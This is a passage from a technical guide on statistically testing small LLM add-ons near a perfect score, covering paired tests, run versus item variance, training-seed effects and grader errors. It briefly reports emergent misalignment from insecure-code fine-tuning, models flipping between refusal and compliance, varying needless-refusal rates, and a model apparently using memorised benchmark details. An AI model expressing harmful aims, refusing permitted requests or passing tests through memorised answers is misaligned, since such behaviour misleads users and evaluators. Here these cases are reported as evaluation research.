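Arawjo later compared more methods for paired pass-or-fail data and preferred an interval by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian model and ran much faster. One simulated case resembled a good add-on near the ceiling, with pass rates of 90% and 98% and no breakages. The Bonett-Price method adds one imaginary repair and one imaginary breakage to the data, then applies the usual paired formula. For the medicines test, the interval is −4.5 to +14.0 points, compared with −1.8 to +11.8 without the imaginary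 pairs.

The simpler Bayesian model gives almost the same range, about −4 to +15 points, and an 88% probability that the file raises the pass rate. That probability comes from the same two repairs as the p-value of 0.5, though it may look much more encouraging. It also depends on a prior that treats the two pass rates as unrelated and allows either to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which few developers would believe of a model with and without a short instruction file.

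### What a hierarchical model adds

A *hierarchical model* describes the groups directly, as the logistic mixed model for arithmetic problems did with its templates. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They designed it for evaluations with several levels, such as repeated attempts at items within subject areas, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. For the medicines test, the model could be

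ln[π / (1 − π)] = α + β · add-on + u(prompt) + v(prompt) · add-on,

where π is the probability that an assertion passes, β is the average effect of the file, u makes some prompts harder than others, and v lets the file help more on some prompts than on others.

Such a model uses *partial pooling*: it estimates each prompt's pass rate partly from its own results and partly from the other prompts' results. Suppose the average pass rate is 95% and the correlation within prompts is about 0.1. A simple hierarchical model then estimates 83% for a prompt that passes 3 of 5 assertions, compared with a raw rate of 60%, and 97% for one that passes all 5. With a correlation of 0.5, each prompt's own results count for more, and the estimates are 66% and 99%.

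The Bayesian part puts a prior on every unknown quantity, including how much prompts differ. The priors keep the estimates finite when one arm has a perfect score, and the interval for β then reflects uncertainty about the correlation. Clustered standard errors use a single estimate of the correlation and don't account for how inaccurate it may be.

Later work also favours hierarchical models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with resampling whole groups in a test of agents. The hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were about a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data. NIST, the US standards institute, found in its report AI 800-3 that mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently, provided their assumptions fit the data.

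Groups of related prompts may also be hard to spot in a safety test, because two differently worded prompts can exploit the same weakness. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and fit a hierarchical model to the groups.

With only two failures, though, the prior still largely determines the result. A developer can check this by refitting the model with a different but equally reasonable prior. If the interval for β moves a lot, the test hasn't measured the effect.

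### Ten requirements per skill

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied an exact test to many small sets. They tested 98 public skill files for software engineering. For each skill, a language model wrote ten requirements, such as adding a configuration loader to an existing project, and automatic checks for each requirement. Four combinations of agent and model attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without it, giving 3,920 pairs of attempts. Each attempt's score was the share of checks it passed.

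The analysis treats each requirement as one observation, however many checks it has, so that related checks aren't counted as independent. For each skill, Han and colleagues averaged the change in score on each requirement over the four combinations, then applied a *sign-flip test* to the ten averages. If the skill has no effect, each change is equally likely to be positive or negative. Ten changes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For pass-or-fail results, the sign-flip test is the same as the exact McNemar test.

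They sorted the skills into three classes:

| Class | Definition | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | Average gain, p < 0.05 | 4 |
| Harmful | Average loss, p < 0.05 | 2 |
| Ineffective | No significant effect | 92 |

The average score rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%, so most of these skills probably did little for these agents. But the label "Ineffective" is too strong for any single skill. According to the study itself, the label means only that ten requirements showed no clear effect in either direction.

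Requirements with zero change add nothing to the test, because flipping the sign of zero leaves it at zero. If four of the ten requirements don't change, the 1,024 sign patterns include only 64 different ones, each repeated 16 times, and the p-value is the same as for the other six alone. The six-pair minimum therefore applies to the requirements that changed. In 69% of the pairs, the score was identical with and without the skill, so on average only about three of ten requirements changed in any one combination. Averaging over the four combinations helps, because a requirement that changed in any of them then counts as changed, unless its changes cancel out.

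As a result, the consistency of an effect can matter more than its size. The skill grafana-dashboards lowered the average score by only 3 points, but it was labelled Harmful because it caused small losses on seven of ten requirements. With Claude Haiku 4.5, github-actions-templates lowered the score by 23 points, because the agent copied a file location from the skill's template instead of following the task. That loss came from three requirements, and three requirements alone cannot produce a p-value below 0.25. The result was not significant.

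Chance alone could also account for most of the six significant results, since 98 tests at the 5% level could produce up to about five false positives. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0005. With ten requirements, the lowest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so no skill could have passed. Passing would take at least 12 requirements that all changed in the same direction.

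Other evidence makes some of the labels credible. The skill viper-configuration raised the score by 18 points on average and helped in all four combinations. All 40 attempts with the skill used the required software library, compared with 20 of the 40 attempts without the skill. The largest loss, 17 points for asyncio-patterns, was similar in all four combinations.

### Assertions that always pass

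Assertions that pass in both arms do not affect the exact test, but they shrink the difference in pass rates. If the developer adds 60 trivial assertions to the medicines test, such as "The answer is in English", the gain falls from 5 points to 2, even though the file is just as useful.

In SWE-Skills-Bench, both attempts passed every check in 1,313 of the 3,920 pairs. These pairs diluted the average gain, but they were not the main reason it was small. Without them, it would be 0.5 points instead of 0.3.

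Once the results are in, deleting the assertions that both arms passed biases the measured gain. Removing the 38 such assertions here would leave the bare model with 0 of 2 and the model with the file with 2 of 2, a gain of 100 points. Some of the 38 might have failed in another run, so deleting them discards the bare model's lucky passes but keeps its unlucky failures.

Deleting every assertion that the bare model passed is worse, because it removes all the breakages and leaves the repairs. Suppose we test a useless add-on on 100 independent assertions, each of which passes 90% of the time with or without it. The bare model fails about 10 of them, and the model with the add-on passes about 9 of those 10 by chance. The deletion removes the 9 or so breakages that would have balanced these repairs, so the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.004.

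A developer can avoid both problems by choosing assertions before the comparison, either by judging their content or by using separate runs of the bare model. Some assertions that the bare model always passes are still worth keeping. If its answers always tell people who have taken too much to seek emergency care, an assertion that checks for this advice cannot show an improvement, but it can detect a file that makes the model omit the advice.

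## Variation between runs and between training runs

Repeating the medicines test would show whether the bare model's two failures happen again. If the file does nothing and every assertion passes independently with probability 0.95 in both arms, the standard deviation of the difference with one run per arm is √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 40), or 4.9 points. Chance alone then produces differences of up to about 10 points either way, and the file scores at least 5 points higher than the bare model in about one test in five. Ten runs per arm shrink the range to about 3 points either way. These ranges are wider if assertions about the same answer tend to fail together.

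Averaging works well here because every assertion has the same chance of passing, so all the noise comes from the runs. In general, the score of one arm on N items with K runs each has two sources of noise:

variance of the score = (item variance + run variance / K) / N.

If pᵢ is the probability that the arm passes item i, the item variance is the variance of pᵢ across items, and the run variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). More runs shrink only the run variance. Three very different models can all average 38 passes out of 40:

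| How the model passes | Item variance | Run variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every assertion passes 95% of the time | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 36 always pass, 4 pass half of the time | 0.0225 | 0.0250 |
| 38 always pass, 2 never pass | 0.0475 | 0 |

The two variances add up to 0.0475 in every row, so a single run is not enough to distinguish these models. A second run helps because the last model fails the same two assertions again, while the first usually fails different ones.

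When two arms are compared, the item variance is the variance of the add-on's true effect across items (ω² in Miller's formula). It is zero if the add-on has the same effect on every item, or no effect at all, even if the items differ greatly in difficulty. It matters only for claims about items outside the test, so a hospital that cares only about eight specific questions can reduce its uncertainty as far as it likes by adding runs.

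For claims that extend beyond the tested questions, extra runs eventually stop helping. In Miller's example of 198 questions, increasing the runs per arm from one to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but even unlimited runs would cut it only to 6.6. With the corrected item variance of 1/12, the three figures are 12.9, 6.8 and 5.7.

### Estimating the two parts

A developer needs at least two runs per item to estimate the split. If an item passes a share p̂ of its K runs, an unbiased estimate of its run variance is p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). The item variance takes more care, because an average over a few runs still contains run noise. Wang subtracts what is left:

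item variance = variance of the item averages − run variance / K.

To estimate how much the true difference between arms varies across items, the developer takes the variance of the averaged differences and subtracts each arm's run variance divided by its number of runs. Suppose we test a useless file with two runs per arm, and every assertion passes 95% of the time. The true difference has zero variance across items, but the averaged differences have a variance of 0.0475 from run noise alone. Without the correction, the developer would mistake this noise for variance that more runs could not reduce.

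Adding items doesn't fix the error, because the leftover noise inflates the estimate just the same. When Wang took five answers per question from MATH500, the uncorrected estimates had errors of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. In a small test, the corrected estimate can be negative, which means the item variance is too small to distinguish from zero.

### How much repeated runs help

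Wang found that run variance usually exceeds item variance in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part. For the two closely related models on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. Averaging 36 runs there would shrink the run part to the size of the item part, and the test could then detect effects about a quarter as large as before. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) in that experiment raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance, to 3.5, well above it.

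The gain can be large on a small test such as HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For a typical pair of models that solve about half of them, Wang calculated that a difference has to be about 12 points to be significant if the analysis is unpaired and uses one run. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A study of code generation seems to point the other way. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. For each model they calculated

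1 + run variance / item variance,

which is how many times larger the variance of a one-run score is than the variance after unlimited runs. The median was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71. For the median model, unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little for repetition to average out.

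The answers differ mainly because Zhou and colleagues measured the score of one model, while Wang measured differences between two. In a single score, the item variance includes every difference in difficulty between problems. Much of that cancels in a paired comparison, because hard problems tend to be hard for both arms. If the arms have equal variances and their pass probabilities have a correlation of ρ across items, the median ratio of 1.34 becomes

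1 + 0.34 / (1 − ρ).

This is 4.4 for a correlation of 0.9 and 7.8 for 0.95. Wang's figure of one sixth corresponds to a ratio of 37. A short instruction file probably leaves most hard prompts hard and most easy ones easy, so a test of such a file should gain more from repeated runs than one would expect from the 1.34.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, accounts for some of the rest. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, while Wang found that run noise tends to dominate between 0.7 and 1.

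The analysis should first average the runs within each item, however many runs there are. Zhou and colleagues also tried treating all 495 runs of a model with one prompt as independent. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the 99 problems tested.

### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

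Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different answers. In theory it shouldn't, because the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which one model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

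Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions. Each answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and everything after that token may differ.

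Rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of operations made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test, the company's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running models. Developers who use a hosted model usually can't turn on such a mode.

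Rounding, like wording, can change a model's scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation across these setups of 9 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared on both. Long chains of reasoning are especially vulnerable because each extra token is another chance for two answers to diverge.

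*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that a server can give different answers to the same request even when it processes requests one at a time, if it reuses stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. A long system prompt is a shared beginning of this kind, so this reuse may affect the two arms differently.

Safety decisions vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying on 19.4% of prompts at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Even the lower figure is larger than the 5 percentage points of headroom on a test with a 95% baseline.

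Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, even when doing so removes all variance between runs. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the item variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The run variance disappears, but the item variance triples to 1/4. The total variance for one run is unchanged, and averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Wang saw this pattern on CRUXEval, a test about the behaviour of short programs. Run noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

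Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero. Near a ceiling, this can hide the failures that matter. A model that includes an overdose warning in 80% of its answers at its normal temperature might include it every time at temperature zero, and the test would miss a failure that one user in five encounters. The developer should test at the temperature users will get.

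A fixed random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, doesn't help much either. The add-on changes the word probabilities, so the same random numbers pick different words in the two arms. For tests with one-token answers, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the correct token as the score. This gives the average over unlimited runs without the need for repeated runs, but it doesn't work for the free-form answers in the medicines test.

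### A fine-tune is one draw from its recipe

If the add-on is a fine-tune, training adds another source of chance. The seed affects matters such as the order of the training examples, so two trainings with the same data and settings produce different models. With S separately trained models, the variance of the recipe's average score gains a term:

training variance / S.

Adding more items or evaluation runs does not reduce the variation between training runs. If retraining typically shifts the score by 2 points, one trained model leaves the training recipe's true score uncertain by about 4 points either way, even with a million prompts. Training five models reduces this to about 2.5 points, including the added uncertainty from estimating the training variance with only five models.

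Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation for safety in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless, general-purpose datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% depending only on the seed.

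Those models also generated text with some randomness, so some of the 9-point spread is run noise. But with 440 prompts, run noise in a score near 77% has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five such scores typically span less than 5 points. Differences in training probably contributed to the rest, although this spread was the widest of many examined. The direction of the effect was much more stable, as fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every combination.

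Seeds can also change whether an effect appears. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it express harmful aims on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds each. Two of the 12 models showed significant misalignment with the first seed, and five did with the second, including the same two. A study with one seed could therefore have reported a prevalence of 17% or 42%.

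The seed may not have changed the true effect in the three inconsistent models. Relative to the control, Llama-3.1-70B lost about 1 point on a 10-point alignment scale with the first seed and 2 with the second, and only the larger loss was significant. The two results could be noisy measurements of the same effect. Averaging over seeds is more informative than counting how many seeds give a significant result.

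Needless refusals may vary especially widely between training runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three ways of training a model to refuse. At matched points in training, the unsafe-answer rate on harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the needless-refusal rate on one test differed by as much as 8 points. The special training data it studied had effects much larger than these gaps. A developer who wants to know whether a safety fine-tune raises needless refusals by 2 points would need to train the model several times.

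Very small tests mix all these sources of chance. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two training runs with identical settings had refusal rates 20 percentage points apart, a difference of two answers out of ten. Each prompt had only one randomly sampled answer, so the results do not show how much of that gap came from training.

The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. A company that plans to release one fine-tuned model can test that model thoroughly and ignore the others its recipe might have produced. A researcher who claims that the recipe makes models safer needs several training runs, as does a company that plans to retrain its model and expects the same result. Training a control model on neutral data, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with secure code, separates the effect of the chosen examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

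### Comparing the base model with itself

A developer can check much of this procedure by comparing the bare model with itself. The developer collects two sets of answers from the bare model, labels one set "with the add-on", and grades and analyzes both as usual. Web companies call this an *A/A test*. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference comes from noise or a fault in the procedure.

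With one run per arm, the variance of this difference is twice the run variance divided by N. If the bare model in the medicines test passes each assertion 95% of the time, one of two identical copies would beat the other by at least 5 points in about 43% of comparisons, so the +5 for the instruction file would be unremarkable. Pairing up ten baseline runs gives 45 such comparisons, but they overlap, so they provide less information than 45 independent ones.

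Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, compared repeated evaluations of identical documentation on a benchmark for repairing the documentation that tells agents how to use software tools. The benchmark has 20 tools with deliberately flawed documentation. The score is a cost based on how many calls to the tool an agent makes, with a large penalty for wrong answers. With the weaker of two models, 95% of the cost ratios fell between 0.64 and 1.56. The usual thresholds count a fall in cost of at least 10% as a "win" and a rise of at least 5% as "harm". By these thresholds, unchanged documentation was classed as a win 11.9% of the time and as harm 19.0% of the time.

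Huang had first estimated the noise from cases in which a repair method left a tool's documentation unchanged. With the stronger model, those cases covered only 11 of the 20 tools and contained no false wins, while the direct comparison found a false-win rate of 9.2%. The repair methods had mostly edited the noisier tools, so the unchanged ones made the benchmark look more precise than it was. A developer testing a skill file could make the same mistake by estimating noise only from prompts on which the agent never opened the file.

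Both the average and the spread of these comparisons can help detect faults. If the set collected second consistently scores lower, the server may have changed or earlier runs may have left files behind. If every run gives the same answers at a normal temperature, the software may be returning stored answers, in which case ten runs give no more information than one. But these comparisons can't show how the add-on's effect varies between items, or detect faults that occur only when the add-on is present.

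### More items or more runs

For a claim about new prompts, a fixed number of answers gives the most precise estimate when each answer is to a different prompt. Eighty independent prompts with one run each and eight prompts with ten runs each both use 80 answers per arm. Run noise adds the same variance to both estimates, but the item variance is divided by 80 in the first case and by 8 in the second. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of dividing a budget on MMLU. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used a pilot to choose between more questions, new wordings and repeats. That plan added questions first, then new wordings when the questions ran out.

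Good prompts cost money, however, and repeating them is cheap. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs from the costs. Adapted to a comparison of two arms, the formula is

K = √[(run variance / item variance) × (cost of a new item / cost of one run in both arms)],

where the run variance is the sum for both arms and the item variance is that of the add-on's effect. Suppose an expert charges $30 to write and check a prompt, one run in both arms costs 10 cents, and the run variance is four times the item variance. The best number of runs is then about 35. The exact number matters little, since ten runs per prompt give an interval only 8% wider for the same budget. One run per prompt makes it twice as wide.

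The two arms need not have the same number of runs. Fraser and colleagues found that scores generally varied more between repeated tests of a fine-tuned model than between repeated tests of its base. Near a ceiling, the arm with the lower score usually varies more. If every item passes 95% of the time without an add-on and 99% with it, the best split has about 2.2 times as many runs without the add-on as with it. This lowers the variance by only 12% compared with an equal split, so equal numbers are usually good enough.

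More elaborate schemes can be more efficient. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 1,100 answers per model on a programming test between new tasks and repeats of earlier ones. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

A simple procedure is enough for most add-on tests:

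1. Run every available item two or three times in each arm and estimate both variances with the small-K correction.
2. If the run variance divided by K is larger than the item variance, add runs.
3. Once it is much smaller, spend the rest of the budget on new items.

Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the variance ratio for the other half. The predictions were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, compared with 0.16 using all five runs. Eight prompts with two failures are too few for such a pilot. That developer could start with ten runs per arm to see whether the same two assertions keep failing, then write more prompts before claiming anything about patients' questions in general.

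## Grading errors near a perfect score

Extra runs average out random variation in the model's answers, but not a grader's systematic mistakes. The bare model's two failures in the medicines test may be grading errors. A grader that wrongly fails 3% of good answers will fail at least two out of 40 good answers about a third of the time.

Two rates describe such a grader. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a share θ of the outputs is truly good, the grader passes a share q₁ of those and a share 1 − q₀ of the rest:

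recorded pass rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

The last term is the same in both arms, so it cancels when we subtract one pass rate from the other. The true difference shrinks by the factor q₀ + q₁ − 1. For a grader that wrongly fails 3% of good outputs and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones, the factor is 0.80 + 0.97 − 1, or 0.77:

| True pass rate | Recorded pass rate | Share of recorded failures that are false |
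|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.2% | 5% |
| 98% | 95.5% | 65% |
| 99.5% | 96.6% | 88% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

An add-on that raises the true pass rate from 98% to 99.5% removes three quarters of the real failures. Recorded failures fall by only a quarter, from 4.5% to 3.4%, because most of the failures recorded without the add-on were passing responses that the grader marked wrongly.

The factor of 0.77 applies at every baseline, but false failures also add noise, which matters more near the ceiling because there is little other noise there. If outcomes in the two arms are independent, detecting a rise from 98% to 99.5% takes about 860 items with a perfect grader and 4,500 with this one. For a rise of the same size from 60%, the number increases only from about 16,600 to 26,100.

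### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (recorded pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A recorded 95.5% becomes (0.955 − 0.20)/0.77, or 98%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction fails if the grader is as likely to pass a bad output as a good one, because the denominator is then zero. The correction can also give impossible values, such as 104% for the perfect score in the medicines test.

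Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to model graders. People label a calibration set of outputs as good or bad, and the grader's results on that set provide estimates of q₁ and q₀. With n graded outputs, a recorded pass rate p, and m₁ good and m₀ bad outputs in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

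[p(1 − p)/n + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Dividing by 0.77² widens the interval even if we know the grader's error rates exactly. For 1,000 outputs with a true pass rate of 98%, the 95% interval is about ±0.9 points with a perfect grader and ±1.7 points with this one. If we estimate the error rates from 250 randomly chosen outputs, about five of which would be bad, the interval grows to about ±3.3 points. Most of the added uncertainty comes from q₁, because nearly all the outputs are good.

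The developer would do better to use those 250 human labels directly, because they give a pass rate with an interval of about ±1.7 points, half as wide as the corrected one. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected model grader gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, assuming that the model can grade unlimited outputs. By their formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right about 86% of the time at a true pass rate of 60%, but more than 98% of the time at a true pass rate of 98%. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, none of the seven model graders they tested met the condition.

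Published intervals may also be too narrow. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common methods treat the error rates as known, and that Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in them but performs poorly. In simulations, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

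When two arms have the same grading error rates, dividing the measured difference between them by 0.77 corrects for those errors. This restores the size of the effect but adds no evidence, because the standard error grows by the same factor.

### Wrong keys and ambiguous items

A grader that matches answers to a key perfectly still gives wrong results if the key is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between wrong keys, ambiguous questions, and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had spread to later benchmarks that reused its questions.

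Items with wrong answer keys put the real ceiling below 100%. According to *Jais 3* (2026), they limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, an Arabic knowledge test, to about 96%. A model that scores 95% there has about 1 point of headroom instead of 5. Few tests have such an estimate. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and used the highest score any model had reached as a stand-in for the ceiling.

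Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked how many of the last failures on 15 older benchmarks were real. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed problem began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty. They called the cleaned sets *platinum* benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. Three of the 15 show how much the results varied:

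| Benchmark | Average errors per model, original | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Dismissing the last few failures on an old test as noise would therefore be a mistake, because about half of those on GSM8K were real model errors. Some followed a pattern, such as one model often rounding up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. Inspecting only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key also misses some flaws, because all the models may agree with a wrong key.

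A later check found even fewer real failures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 answers that had been marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Of these, 194 were due to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to grading errors and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6P/18, which is the same value.

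Tests that run code produce similar errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 software repair tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the 500-task benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. A later model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case apparently by using a missing detail memorized from its training data. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were also broken. Some of those had the opposite fault, with tests too incomplete to reject unfinished repairs.

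A pass on a flawed item can also be a sign that the add-on is harmful. The developer wrote both the medicines file and its test, so if they misremember a maximum dose, both will contain the wrong figure. The bare model then fails by giving the right dose while the model with the file passes by giving the wrong one, so the test records a dangerous change as an improvement.

### When the grader treats the arms differently

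So far, the grader's error rates have been the same in both arms, so grading could shrink a difference but not reverse it. If the rates differ, the test can show a gain that doesn't exist or hide a real one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) derives the recorded difference as

(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true difference + e₁θ₁ − e₀(1 − θ₁),

where q₀ and q₁ now describe the arm without the add-on, θ₁ is the true pass rate with the add-on, and e₁ and e₀ are the changes in sensitivity and specificity when the grader moves to the arm with the add-on. In the paper's example, sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 95% and the true pass rate with the add-on is 65%. If the grader is 3 points less sensitive to outputs produced with the add-on, a true gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25. More items only make the wrong answer more precise.

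Near the ceiling, θ₁ is almost 1, so the difference shifts by nearly the full change in sensitivity. For the add-on that truly raises the pass rate from 98% to 99.5%, a 1.2-point drop in sensitivity would eliminate the recorded gain.

Model graders have several biases that could cause this. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) lists biases toward longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from the same or a related model. Safety add-ons raise a further problem because they often make a model more apologetic. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether model graders rate an answer as safer if it begins with an apology or offers help with something else. Apologetic language could flip their safety preferences by up to 98%, according to a summary in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

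Good overall accuracy doesn't rule out differences in a scorer's error rate between conditions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied how often models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different prompts. An automatic scorer agreed with a separate model's ratings on 92% of a balanced sample. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% between prompts, though the samples were too small to establish that the rates really differed. A larger check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. By the scorer's results, one prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points, but by the separate model's ratings the increase was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Those ratings came from a language model too, so they may be wrong.

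In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared three model graders with software test results on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the grader's errors differed detectably between the two versions. On a customer-service test, one grader reversed a nine-point gap because it penalized a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. Instruction files often teach such habits.

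The Rogan-Gladen correction can increase the error in a comparison if it uses error rates from only one arm. When Li corrected new versions with rates measured on old ones, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Fiedler found a similar problem with two models answering biology questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The better model was truly 4.8 points ahead, but one grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

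Adding graders may not help if they share a preference. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that model graders tended to disagree with human votes on the same cases, and that a majority vote of five graders was no better than the best single grader.

Blind grading is an easy precaution. The developer removes the labels, shuffles the answers from both arms and hides the add-on's text from the grader. This prevents favouritism based on labels, but the style of an answer may still reveal which arm it came from. The developer can test whether style affects the grades by adding a standard apology to some of the bare model's answers and grading them again. If the pass rate changes, the grader is responding to the apology.

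Deterministic checks, such as a script that looks for a dose, apply the same rule to every answer and do not favor answers that apologize. But they are sensitive to format. A script that accepts "4 g" and rejects "4,000 mg" will record a gain for any file that tells the model to write doses in grams.

### Reviewing the pairs that disagree

Human review takes little work near the ceiling because the two arms rarely get different grades. Suppose an add-on raises the true pass rate from 98% to 99.5% on 1,000 prompts by repairing 15 answers and breaking none. With the grader from the first example, the developer would see about 41 apparent repairs and 29 apparent breakages, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.15. A person who reads both answers in those 70 pairs would find about 12 real repairs, no real breakages and 58 grading errors. The exact p-value is then 0.0005, and the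 reviewer has read 140 answers instead of 2,000.

This review misses about three of the 15 repairs because the grader gave both answers the same result, usually by passing the bad one. This lowers the estimated gain from 1.5 points to about 1.2. Missed pairs are a bigger problem if the grader favours one arm. For example, if it passes bad answers from the model with the add-on because they contain an apology, some breakages will be graded as two passes and the reviewer won't see them. The developer should therefore also review a random sample of pairs where both answers got the same grade.

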